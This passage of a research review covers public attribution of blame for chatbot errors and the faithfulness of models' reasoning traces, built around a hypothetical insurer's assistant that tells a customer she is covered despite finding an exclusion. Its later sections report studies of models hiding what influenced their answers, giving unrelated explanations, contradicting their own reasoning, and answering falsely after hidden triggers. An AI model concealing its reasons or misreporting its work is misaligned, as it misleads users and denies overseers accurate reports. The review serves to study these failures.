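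A further experiment with 101 participants had a similar result. The AI had shown violent videos to a three-year-old, and some participants read that it was called Tony, played the guitar and could "make intentional decisions". That last detail alone could account for the extra blame, since it implies that the system chose what it did. The experiment with the hiking and the dog is better evidence that a humanlike character is enough to increase blame.

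Only one of these lines of research concerns an AI that gives people wrong information. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024), participants judged an AI system's incorrect classification in a mushroom-picking game. They blamed each party according to whether it should and could have prevented the mistake, as the path model predicts. Whether they saw a mind in the AI affected blame only indirectly. In the insurer's case, this suggests that giving the assistant a friendly name would affect blame less than whether the customer thinks it was able to read the policy correctly. The assistant had found the right clause in its written working, which is good evidence that it was able to.

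### Why comparisons with human wrongdoers disagree

Some studies have found that people blame AI systems more than humans, and others that people blame them less or about equally. The results differ partly because the studies make different comparisons. Carro and Lagnado's data, for example, suggest that people blame AI more than its user but less than a person who does the same thing.

Stuart and Kneer had 513 participants read about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. The act was always the same, but Jarvis was either an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that "can make its own decisions". Stuart and Kneer also varied whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether many people fell ill or nobody did because heavy rain diluted the fertiliser. Participants thought the act equally wrong whoever had done it. They blamed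 the robot somewhat less than the human or the company, but this difference was small compared with the effect of Jarvis knowing about the danger.

Participants also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, although people usually blame someone more, or at least no less, when harm results. Stuart and Kneer think people may sense that blaming a robot for real harm would let the responsible humans escape blame. The evidence for this is thin, since the drop was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not. A study by Hong, which they cite, found nearly the opposite. Participants blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, and the gap grew as the harm increased.

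People may also expect different things of machines. In experiments by Malle and colleagues, a runaway trolley was about to kill several people, and a human or a robot could divert it so that it killed only one. Participants blamed a human more for diverting it and a robot more for doing nothing. They seem to have wanted the robot to save as many people as possible. They also treated a humanlike robot much like a person, but blamed a mechanical-looking one more when it failed to save the larger number.

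Research on cars is also inconsistent. Nguyen and colleagues contrast two studies. In one, by Awad and others, the automated member of a driving team got less blame than the human when both made mistakes. In the other, by Franklin and others, automated drivers got more blame in every situation. Sympathy may explain some of this, since people can imagine being a tired driver but not a steering program.

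*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) offers a simpler account. In its experiments, people blamed whoever had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that was a human or a machine. This could fit many of the conflicting results if people apply one standard of blame but sometimes hold machines to different norms. Blame for a misleading answer would then depend mainly on what people expect of an assistant that has the full text of the policy. A customer might forgive a clerk but not a program for overlooking a clause on page 30, or she might expect less of the program from the start.

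The older results also need some caution because they predate ChatGPT. Shank and DeSanti published in 2018, Stuart and Kneer published in 2021, and Joo collected her data in early 2022. Few of their participants would have had long conversations with a language model. Robots that make their own decisions were still mostly fiction to them, and they could rely only on the researchers' descriptions.

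### Can a model lie?

Calling an answer a lie is a stronger accusation than calling it wrong. *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) gives three usual marks of a lie: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. An older study by Coleman and Kay found that the speaker's belief mattered most to ordinary people, and whether the statement was actually false mattered least.

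Kneer tested whether people apply the same concept to robots. His 333 American participants read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, so he replies that she is not in the hotel. In half the stories she is in her office and his reply is false, while in the other half she has left the hotel without his knowledge and his reply is true.

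When the statement was false, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, whether Ken was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. In every version, about three quarters or more thought that Ken intended to deceive the guest, though when the statement was true they were more likely to think this of the human. On average, they blamed the robot as much as the human.

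People still judge an intention to deceive separately from blame for deceiving. Most participants thought Ken intended to deceive whether or not the manager had gone out, yet they blamed him less if his statement turned out to be true. In the fertiliser experiment, participants were about as willing to say that the robot knew it would pollute the water as that the human did, but they blamed the robot less. They did not switch to a weaker version with "knew" in quotation marks when Stuart and Kneer offered it. Someone could likewise believe that the insurer's assistant meant to mislead the customer and still blame only the company that put it on the website.

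Kneer's result probably overstates how readily people would accuse a chatbot of lying. Participants learn from the story what Ken, the robot, knows and thinks, and what reason he has to deceive. All the questions are about Ken, so participants had no way to blame the hotel or the robot's maker. Zhan and colleagues' interviewees had no such account of what ChatGPT was thinking, and most did not believe that it deceives on purpose. The closest equivalent for the insurer's customer is the assistant's reasoning, if the insurer lets her see it.

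When the statement was false, the share of Kneer's participants who called it a lie was about ten percentage points higher than the share who saw an intention to deceive. Kneer suggests that some of them had in mind what other researchers call an "indifferent lie", in which the speaker does not care whether the listener is deceived. This idea may suit language models better than that of a lie told with intent to deceive. A customer might see an assistant's false answer as an indifferent lie if she thinks the assistant was built to please her, without regard for the truth.

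People also object to some machine lies much more than others. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) describes a study in which people accepted a robot's lie about the outside world if it spared someone pain, but not a lie about the robot's own capabilities. According to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, each of the 498 participants read one of three stories, and the worst ratings went to a robot that concealed a capacity or internal state it had. An assistant that misdescribes its own workings might therefore offend people more than one that misdescribes a policy, although approval ratings do not show whom people would blame.

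### The model as scapegoat

In 2020, Stanford Medical Center put only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident doctors on the list for the first round of COVID-19 vaccinations, though the list included some administrators and people working from home. The hospital's leaders apologised and pointed to "very complex algorithms". Some protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks". Joo uses the incident to ask whether blaming an AI system lets the people behind it escape blame.

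Her answer depends on how she measured blame. In a study of 180 people, participants divided 100% of the responsibility for incidents such as a photo service's racist labels among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government, so any increase in the AI's share had to reduce someone else's. Each extra point of mind that participants perceived in the AI, on a 7-point scale, was associated with about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3 fewer for the company. The company's share also fell in the experiment with Tony, which used fixed shares too. But blame on the company did not fall in the experiment with Tay, where participants rated each party separately. Neither of Joo's results for Tony would have been significant on the usual two-sided test; she used one-sided tests, which count only a change in the predicted direction. The AI always got less blame than the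 company, even when it had a name and a hobby.

Other studies offer some evidence of scapegoating. Kneer cites experiments he ran with Stuart in which people blamed a human less when that human acted through a robot. In the last of Meier and colleagues' three studies, more blame for one party meant less for the other, whether each was human or machine. Under that pattern, blaming a model would reduce the blame on its company, and vice versa.

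Working alongside an AI can also make a person seem more responsible for a mistake. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. The stories described a bank's two-member lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, without indicating which member was at fault. Participants held the human member more responsible when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. They did so even when they had to imagine being that human. This conflicts with earlier research that Joo cites, in which people took the credit when a joint decision with an AI went well and blamed the AI when it went badly.

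Participants' ratings of the AI's autonomy accounted for the effect, but their ratings of how much of a mind it had did not. They saw the AI as less free to choose, so they assigned the responsibility to its colleague. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (2024) reports that people blame someone more for an AI's mistake if that person could in theory have taken control, even if they lacked the time or ability to do so. An insurer that gives its assistant a name and a cheerful personality might shift a little blame onto it, but putting a telephone number beside the chat window could shift more onto a customer who did not call.

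## How people divide blame among developer, deployer and user

When a chatbot on a company's website gives a wrong answer, people tend to blame that company more than the firm that built the chatbot, and hardly anyone mainly blames the customer. In the largest source of evidence, a YouGov survey across 17 markets, 54% of consumers put most of the blame on the company using the chatbot and 26% on its developer. The survey probably dates from spring 2024, because YouGov's article describes an airline chatbot's false promise of a discount as recent news, and a Canadian tribunal decided that dispute in February 2024.

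Another 3% put most of the blame on the customers, 3% blamed nobody, and the other 14% presumably had no opinion. Even fewer people might have thought of the developer if the answer options hadn't mentioned it.

Overall, 71% of respondents thought companies should generally be held responsible for their chatbots' errors. Great Britain (81%), Australia (80%), Hong Kong (78%) and Canada (76%) were near the top, and France (57%), India (63%) and Germany (64%) were near the bottom. These differences may have little to do with AI, because the French were also the least likely to hold a company responsible for errors on its website (67%), and the British were the most likely (88%).

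Across all markets, 79% held companies responsible for their websites and 76% for mistakes by customer service staff. In the United States, 74% held them responsible for chatbots and 76% for staff. The public therefore considers a company that replaces its staff with a chatbot almost as responsible as before.

Customers may even blame a company more when a chatbot lets them down than when an employee does. Pavone, Munzel and Meyer-Waarden found this in experiments on poor service (*Rage Against the Machine*, 2023), and explain it by the chatbot's apparent lack of intention and control. This is compatible with YouGov's finding that most people think the company should answer for an error in either case, because an employee can take some of the blame for a particular failure, while a chatbot that seems to control nothing leaves more of it for the company. Pavone and colleagues add that making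 a chatbot look humanlike might soften customers' judgement of the company.

### What people know about the developer

ChatGPT users see the developer's name on the product, and half of Zhan and colleagues' respondents held ChatGPT's designers or creators responsible for deceptive answers. In YouGov's survey, where customers dealt with another company instead of the developer, only a quarter put the developer first. People may blame the brand they see, but the surveys differ in too many other ways to establish that.

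People also know little about what developers do. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, such as one in which it fails to list an African country beginning with K. Participants were widely aware of faults visible in the output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of faults in design and release, such as a developer's careless data collection. Someone who never considers training as a source of error has no reason to ask whether the developer trained the model badly.

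In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, many participants distinguished between the code, the programmer who wrote it and the company that deployed it. When Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking story described a developer's poor testing, participants blamed the developer heavily. Blame probably depends more on learning what a developer did wrong than on learning that a developer exists.

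People may agree less about who is to blame when they consider more candidates. In *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) showed 58 American consumers a news report about a company's faulty chatbot. The report included an argument for blaming each of four parties: the company, the chatbot, its developer and the consumers. Participants reached no clear consensus. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to be cautious about the majority in YouGov's survey, whose respondents chose from a list without hearing arguments for blaming anyone.

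General reading about AI seems to have less influence. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 815 Americans rank the parties in short stories by responsibility, read several articles, and then rank the parties in similar stories. Some of the stories resemble the insurer's case. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours and a customer arrives to find the restaurant closed. In another, the chatbot gives wrong information about allergens and a customer nearly dies.

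Whether an article described AI in human terms had little or no effect on the rankings. Articles about catastrophic dangers made participants more pessimistic about AI's effect on society but hardly changed how they ranked users and companies. Hou and colleagues offered "the developer or deployer" as a single option, so we cannot tell from the rankings whether people would blame the restaurant or its supplier more.

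### Whether the customer had a choice

For *When AI-chatbots disappoint*, Castillo, Canhoto and Said (2024) interviewed 39 people, some of whom had used chatbots voluntarily while others felt forced to. They then ran two experiments, each with more than 300 Americans, in which a customer service chatbot failed. Half the participants had to use the chatbot, and the others believed they could have chosen another way to get help.

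Participants who had no choice held the company more responsible, partly because the service fell further short of their expectations. They also thought the company had been better able to prevent the failure, and that ability is a condition for blame in the path model. The size of the effect depended on the type and seriousness of the failure.

The insurer would therefore probably get more blame if it had closed its telephone line. It is less certain that keeping the line open would make the customer blame herself, because the experiments examined how much responsibility people placed on the company. They also covered poor service in general. A customer is annoyed at once when a chatbot cannot complete a task, but she may stay satisfied for weeks after a confident false answer.

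### Severity, and who should pay

Severe harm may increase blame for the deployer more than for the developer. The evidence comes from *Blaming Humans and Machines*, which calls the organisation that deploys the AI system the "user". In one of the paper's studies, 406 participants read about Taylor, a woman who went to hospital with symptoms of a heart attack. The hospital's AI system classified her as non-critical, and she waited eight hours. In half the stories a doctor then examined her and prescribed medication, and in the other half she died.

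Taylor's death increased blame for everyone, but most of all for the hospital. Her death explained about 7% of the variation in blame for the hospital and 2% of the variation in blame for the developer. The developer's blame depended more on the system's stated reason for its decision. Participants blamed the developer considerably more if the system had classified Taylor as non-critical because she was a woman, and that reason had a smaller effect on blame for the hospital. An earlier study of 209 people, in which an AI system rejected Taylor's job application, found a similar difference between the developer and the hiring company.

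*Blaming Humans and Machines* suggests that people blame each party for what it controls. A developer determines how a system reaches its decisions, while a hospital decides whether to adopt it and how it will affect patients. By the same logic, a larger loss would mostly increase blame for the insurer, and evidence that training had taught the model to please customers would mostly increase blame for the developer. But people may react less strongly to an overly agreeable model than to sex discrimination, which is an unusually offensive fault.

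Participants in both studies gave the developer and the deployer similar obligations to make sure the decision was correct. On a scale from 0 to 6, the averages in the hiring study were 4.1 for the developer and 4.0 for the hiring company. In the hospital study, they were 4.4 for the developer and 4.7 for the hospital. These figures are much closer together than YouGov's, probably in part because YouGov made people choose.

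Expectations about payment are the reverse of YouGov's result. *Human Perceptions of AI-Caused Harm* (2025), a chapter from the same line of research, reports that people expect both the developers and the users of machines to pay damages, with developers paying the largest share in most situations. The comparison with YouGov is loose, because the "user" of a machine could be a private person who sold the victim nothing. Still, someone might well blame the insurer most for the false answer but expect the developer to pay more of the $2,000.

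### An AI therapist, its developer and a clinician

People also seem to shift blame more easily from software to its maker than from an employee to a supervisor. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* (2025), Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado described a patient who harmed herself a few hours after talking to a therapist. For some of the 298 participants, the therapist was BeBetter, an AI system developed by a company that Alex had founded. For the others, the therapist was Ben, who worked for a helpline where Alex was the founder and lead trainer. In both versions, a clinician named Carol had recommended the service, and the therapist was caring, scripted or cold.

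Participants rated the blame due to the therapist, Alex and Carol separately from 0 to 100. When Ben, the human therapist, was cold, they blamed him much more than Alex or Carol. When BeBetter, the AI therapist, was cold, blame did not differ reliably among the three. The paper's abstract reports the same contrast for the scripted therapist, but the detailed results for that therapist show it only in ratings of cause. Participants gave more blame overall when the therapist was an AI, but they blamed the AI therapist about as much as the human one, so most of the extra blame must have gone to Alex and Carol.

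Participants' explanations fit this reading. Of those who read about Ben, 19.6% mentioned how directly someone was involved in the outcome, compared with 8% of those who read about BeBetter. One participant wrote that the founder should have trained the software better "before playing with people's lives". When the AI was scripted or cold, participants also thought Alex was better able than BeBetter to foresee the harm.

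Alex's company both builds the AI therapist and offers it to patients, so the study cannot show how people would divide blame between an insurer and its supplier. Carol is more like a travel agent who tells a customer to ask the insurer's assistant about cover. The results suggest that people could partly blame such an agent for a bad answer, even though she neither built the assistant nor put it online.

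### When people say that the user should have checked

Few people hold the victim most responsible when they must choose one party. In the more recent YouGov poll about AI break-ins, only 7% of Britons put most of the responsibility on the company whose systems were breached. The share was also small in the chatbot survey.

Many people think that users should check what a chatbot tells them. In F-Secure's *Consumer AI Survey April 2026*, 89.5% of respondents felt that checking answers was their job, not the chatbot's. F-Secure, which sells security products, surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and Britain. It also found that 35.5% of users rarely or never check answers that sound confident. If both figures describe the same people, at least a quarter of them think checking is their job but rarely or never do it when an answer sounds confident.

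That probably leads people to blame themselves. The insurer's customer might think she should have read the policy, and remember that she always meant to check such things. But accepting a duty to check is different from taking the blame after a loss. F-Secure also offered only the user and the chatbot as choices, leaving out both companies. Someone who says checking is her job, not the chatbot's, may still think an insurer should not publish false statements about its own policies.

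People are probably more willing to blame a user when everyone else has behaved well. Qiao and colleagues did not ask participants to rate the patient, because the subject was too sensitive, but some participants mentioned her actions anyway, in 23.9% of explanations when the therapist was caring, 10.3% when it was scripted and 4% when it was cold. If an insurer had tested its assistant and linked the relevant clause beside each answer, a customer's failure to check would be more noticeable.

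If the path model is right, expertise should matter too. An insurance broker who used the assistant would know that policies often exclude work commitments, and where to look. She would also have a professional obligation to get the answer right for her clients. An ordinary customer is less able to spot the error and relies on the insurer because it wrote the policy. Some of Shi and colleagues' participants thought that all users should be vigilant, but it is unclear how much vigilance they would expect from a layperson.

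Companies sometimes try to use this expectation in their own defence. In a second study, Jimenez Barreto and colleagues had 586 Americans read a news story about an invented airline whose chatbot had failed. The story blamed the airline, the chatbot, the developer or consumers. The airline then blamed consumers, with or without expressing empathy. When it expressed no empathy, its reputation was 3.96 on a 7-point scale if the story had also blamed consumers and 3.46, the lowest score, if the story had blamed someone else. When it expressed empathy, its reputation was about 4.3 whoever the story had blamed.

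Kind words can evidently soften a denial, but the study is weak evidence that blaming customers works. The airline blamed them in every version, so there is no comparison with an airline that admitted its mistake or kept quiet. The study also measured the airline's reputation and readers' sympathy for the airline, and readers may have thought better of a polite airline without believing its customers were at fault.

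### Whether a disclaimer moves the blame

If the insurer had printed the warning "This assistant can make mistakes. Check important information." under the chat window, its lawyers might have hoped to shift blame to the customer. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) similarly says that an effective warning might make a user more liable for defamation if they repeat a false claim.

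But a warning can do this only if people notice it and take it seriously. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that people who see the same warning repeatedly may stop noticing it, while others may take it as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. In the second case, the customer would be more likely to rely on the false answer. Whether she would then deserve more blame is debatable, since the insurer's own warning would have helped to reassure her.

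Under the path model, even a warning that everyone reads could reasonably lead an observer to blame both the customer and the insurer more. The warning gives the customer a reason to expect errors and tells her how to avoid one, which makes the loss easier for her to prevent. It is also evidence that the insurer expected errors and put the assistant online anyway. Asking observers to divide blame into shares that total 100 might hide this increase.

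The wording probably matters as well. A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help the customer see that this one is wrong. If the notice said that cover depends on the reason for cancelling and linked to the exclusions, she would know what to check. She would look more careless for ignoring that notice than for ignoring a general warning, and the insurer would look more careful for having written it. A general warning is more likely to lead to a dispute over what each of them should have done.

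None of the studies described here compared blame for the same false answer with and without a disclaimer. The disclaimer's effect on blame is therefore a modest prediction from a theory about how people judge each other.

### Why the deployer comes first

People may blame the deployer because they can see it, though visibility seems to matter mainly because people know more about the parties they deal with. Visibility would explain why people overlook faults in training, and why directness came up so often in judgements of the human therapist. But YouGov's respondents put the deployer first even though the question mentioned the developer, and Qiao and colleagues' participants did not blame the AI therapist reliably more than the developer behind it.

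Control has better support. It fits the results on forced use and the finding that harm and unfairness affect different parties. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of the idea directly by asking mock jurors whether each party had caused the harm, had an obligation to prevent it, and had the capacity to do so. The jurors later divided the fault. Among pairs of parties that a juror thought had caused the harm unintentionally, the one with more obligation and capacity got at least as much fault in 84% of cases, compared with about 58% if the shares were shuffled at random.

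These judgements were much worse at predicting how much fault each party would get. When a juror gave two parties the same answers on obligation and capacity, their shares of fault were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. The judgements can therefore predict which party is likely to get more blame, but other influences may have a large effect on how much each gets.

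Control alone also does not easily explain YouGov's figures, since the developer has more power over the model than a company that merely uses it. A company controls a web page, an employee and a chatbot to very different degrees, yet similar numbers of people hold it responsible for all three. They may think that a company owes its customers correct information however it provides it, which is the obligation in the path model.

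Profit is a weak reason to blame one company more than the other, because the insurer and the developer both make money from the assistant. A commercial motive might still matter, although Carro and Lagnado's participants did not blame the developer more when it wanted to beat its competitors. A better test would be an insurer that used a chatbot only to save money on staff, particularly if compared with a charity that could not afford staff.

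Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Hans that found no support for the simple form of the idea that jurors favour victims because companies can afford to pay. The jurors she studied held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, but they were also more suspicious of injured people. Nguyen and colleagues did not tell their own jurors what any party could afford, so their data cannot show whether ability to pay affected the jurors' answers. The expectation that developers will pay most could reflect their ability to pay, but it could also reflect a belief that developers had the most control.

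Separating these explanations would require an experiment in which every participant reads the same misleading answer, such as a false statement about cancellation cover. Researchers could vary whose brand appears on the page, whether the story mentions a separate developer, or whether the insurer is rich or close to bankruptcy. They could also replace the customer with a broker or add a disclaimer. None of the studies described here made these comparisons, and *Who is to blame when AI fails?* (Mercieca and Castillo, 2026) still describes customers' judgements of chatbot failures as a neglected subject. Self-blame would need a different design, in which some participants rely on a false answer and lose real money while others only watch.

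## How a model's written reasoning can differ from its answer

If the insurer's customer sees the assistant's reasoning trace, she may take it as a record of what the assistant knew when it answered her. Whether she is right depends on how models produce these traces.

A language model writes one small piece of text, or token, at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. A reasoning model does the same, but its developer has trained it to work through a problem in writing before answering. As the programmer Armin Ronacher explains, this written reasoning, called the trace, is ordinary text. The model writes one marker before the trace and another before the answer, and software uses the markers to send the trace and the answer to different places. According to OpenAI, a trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

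A model writes its reasoning trace before its answer, so the trace can influence the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested this on three models with 50 requests, such as one for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each request had an obvious candidate, here Einstein, whom the models included more than 99% of the time. When the researchers inserted a line into the trace giving a reason to leave out the obvious candidate, the rate fell to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason.

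A model's written reasoning is only a partial record of how it reached its answer, because each token results from a vast number of calculations that the model never writes down. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) cites research by Boppana and others, who examined models' internal activity and found that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing out reasoning. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that when a model gave opposite answers to the same question, its step-by-step reasoning usually stayed very similar and only the last step changed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

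### Unfaithful traces, omissions and contradictions

A trace can leave out something that influenced the answer. Suppose the insurer instructs the assistant to sound positive about cover, and this tips the answer towards yes, but the trace mentions only the policy. The trace is then unfaithful, meaning that it does not accurately reflect what produced the answer. A reader could not detect this by comparing the trace with the answer, because the two may agree perfectly.

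An answer can also omit something that is in the trace. The assistant might find the exclusion for work commitments and then tell the customer only that her policy includes cancellation cover.

The answer can also contradict the trace. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) gives the example of a model that works out that x = 3, checks the result, and then answers x = 5. The insurer's assistant did much the same if its trace concluded that the customer was not covered. If the trace only quoted the clause and never applied it to her, the assistant ignored the clause but did not reverse a conclusion.

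These failures require different evidence. Santano (2026) points out in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* that anyone with the trace and the answer can check whether they fit together, but that testing faithfulness requires an experiment. Someone has to change a possible influence, such as the insurer's instructions, and see whether the answer changes. The insurer and the developer can do that, but the customer can't.

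Santano used an AI judge to look for mismatches between three models' written reasoning and their answers on safety tests. Weighing several options before choosing one did not count as a mismatch, nor did giving a short answer that followed from the reasoning. Mismatch rates ranged from 0% to 26% across models and tests. On open-ended moral questions, two of the models had rates of about 1% and the third had 10%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, on multiple-choice questions, but Google supplied only summaries of that model's reasoning, so the summaries may have caused some of the mismatches. The judge also missed some mismatches that Santano had planted in practice examples.

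### What users can see, and who decides

People who use a product built on a leading commercial model do not normally see the full trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for businesses that build on its Claude models, no setting returns the raw reasoning. A business can request a summary, which a different model writes. Without that request, current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 return no readable reasoning. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and provides summaries only on request. Google does the same, according to its *Gemini thinking*. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model and see its full trace.

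The developer therefore decides how much of the reasoning the insurer can get, and the insurer decides how much to show the customer. If the insurer had used a current Claude model and kept the default setting, it would have received only an encrypted copy of the reasoning, and neither the insurer nor the customer could have read the passage about the exclusion. Asking the assistant to repeat its reasoning might not help, because several current Claude models may refuse such requests.

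### Testing traces with hints

To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers need to know at least one thing that influenced its answer. In a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. If a model switched to that answer when given the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, and faithful reasoning would mention it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

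Young used the same method with 12 open-weight models and 498 exam questions, and made every hint point to a wrong answer. Some hints cited a Stanford professor's opinion or an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. Others presented the wrong answer as the one the grading software expected, or as one taken from the answer key without permission. In about 35,000 responses, the models chose the hinted answer 10,506 times. For *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young searched the trace and the answer in each of these cases for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

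| Hint mentioned in the trace | Hint mentioned in the answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in two thirds of these cases. Reading the traces too would have revealed it in most of those, but in 11.8% of cases the model didn't mention the hint in either.

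The share of cases in which the model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning trace ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. It also varied with the type of hint. When models followed the professor's hint, they mentioned it in both the trace and the answer 58.8% of the time, but when they followed their own supposed earlier answer, they mentioned it only in the trace 72.2% of the time.

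A model's reasoning traces can be faithful even when its answers leave out what influenced them. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the most faithful traces of the 12 models in *Lie to Me*, at 89.9%. Yet in 92.5% of the cases where it followed a hint, it mentioned the hint in the trace but not in the answer. An insurer that chose this model for its faithful traces would lose that benefit if it hid them.

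The 55.4% figure is less damning than it sounds. Young read more than 60 cases closely and found that the models with the highest rates mostly wrote a long trace, followed the hint, and then answered with a single letter. On an anatomy question, for example, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that A was correct, noted that the answer key had C, and answered "C". Santano's rules would not count this as a mismatch, because the answer follows from the reasoning, although the reader gets no reasons. The insurer's assistant did worse, because its answer conflicted with the clause it had found.

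In one of Young's examples, DeepSeek-R1 was asked about diabetic patients with catheters. Its trace contained a medical reason for choosing B, but its answer defended the hinted option, D, with an explanation about dilute urine that appeared nowhere in the trace. In another example, GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its trace that it would not state that D was false, "to avoid confusion". This is evidence that the omission was planned, although the stated reason was clarity and not a wish to mislead.

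### What keyword matching misses

A keyword search is a crude test of whether a model mentioned a hint. It would miss a reference to the professor as someone knowledgeable. Young's list also includes ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", which could appear in a trace for reasons unrelated to the hint. Traces are usually much longer than answers, so they have more chances to contain a keyword, which probably accounts for part of the imbalance in the table.

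Some responses also hit a length limit, which could cut off an answer before it mentioned the hint. Young estimates that this added at most about three percentage points to the overall rate. However, 27% of the responses from Step-3.5-Flash, the model with the highest rate, hit the limit.

A model may mention a hint without presenting it as a reason for its answer. For example, it could note the professor's opinion and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 traces. A simple text search rated 74.4% of them faithful. Adding a panel of AI judges for the unclear cases raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the model had relied on the hint, rated 69.7% faithful. For the professor hint, the figures were 97.3% with the panel method and 53.9% with Claude.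 Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one of these two methods and seventh by the other.

Comparisons between studies are therefore risky. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1, with Claude as the judge, was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's 39%. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge applied a broader definition of a mention.

### Asking a model why it answered as it did

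A customer who cannot see the trace might ask the assistant to explain its answer. Hao and colleagues tested this by asking each model why it had left out Einstein or another obvious candidate. When the inserted reason was a hatred of humans, the three models disclosed it in 1.0%, 5.1% and 17.9% of replies. With a milder reason, such as that pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name, the rates rose to between 14.2% and 70.9%. When the models did not disclose the inserted reason, they usually gave an unrelated one, such as that Einstein overshadows other scientists.

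Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment, and they found internal activity associated with flattery and deception while the models gave these explanations. But training that discourages hateful language could also make a model less likely to repeat the hateful reason, which would fit the higher disclosure rates for milder reasons. The reported rates may also be too low. In one part of the paper, the researchers describe asking only when a model had left out the candidate, but in another they describe asking in all 30,000 cases. If they asked in every case, some questions were about omissions that had not happened.

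A product's settings can make an accurate explanation even less likely. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 did not have access to their reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. If the insurer's assistant ran on one of these models and the customer later asked why it had said she was covered, it would have to guess the reason from the visible conversation, and the guess could be wrong.

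### Why a mismatch does not prove deceit

*Confidently Deceptive* counts a mismatch as deception only if the misleading answer serves some aim other than informing the user. The model may have lost the clause, or it may have raised the exclusion in its trace and then rejected it, for instance because the customer bought an upgrade that covers work commitments. If the insurer received the trace as a summary, the model that wrote the summary might have kept the exclusion and dropped the upgrade. The customer would then see a contradiction that was not in the original trace.

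Training is another possible cause. Developers often reward a model for a correct final answer without checking whether the reasoning supports it. *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained four small models this way on tasks that combined images and text. Mismatches between the trace and the answer persisted throughout training and often became more common. When the two pointed to different conclusions, the answer was more often correct. The models had apparently learned to reach right answers without relying on what they wrote in the trace. Young hypothesizes that similar training explains the omissions in the hint experiments.

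Cao and colleagues then added a reward for reasoning that matched the answer. In one of the two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mismatches fell from 8–16% of responses, depending on the test, to 2.5–8.3%, and accuracy rose slightly on every test. The smaller models improved less consistently. Developers can therefore reduce mismatches, which bears on whether they could have prevented a particular one. But the reward does not guarantee faithfulness, because a model could earn it by writing reasoning that fits an answer it reached another way.

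One transcript would rarely be enough to tell these explanations apart, but a pattern across many would help more. If the assistant often found an exclusion yet told customers they were covered, and never made the opposite mistake, random error would be an unlikely cause. But training that rewarded pleasing answers could produce the same pattern without any aim to deceive.

In *Confidently Deceptive*, models rated how likely their own answers were to be true, and they tended to give deceptive answers low ratings. Where nobody had told the models to deceive, these ratings separated deceptive from other answers with a score of up to 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, some models trained to answer falsely after a hidden trigger rated their false answers as likely to be true. If the insurer's assistant gave its answer about cover a low rating, that would strengthen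 the case for deceit, but a high rating would not rule it out.

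## How users respond to written reasoning, and whom they blame when it does not match the answer

A trace that contradicts the answer can protect the insurer's customer only if she reads it, notices the contradiction and stops relying on the answer. The trace can also matter after she has lost her money and wants to know who was at fault. Researchers have studied in some detail whether users read traces, notice contradictions and rely on the answers, but they have hardly studied whom users blame.

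### Whether people read the trace

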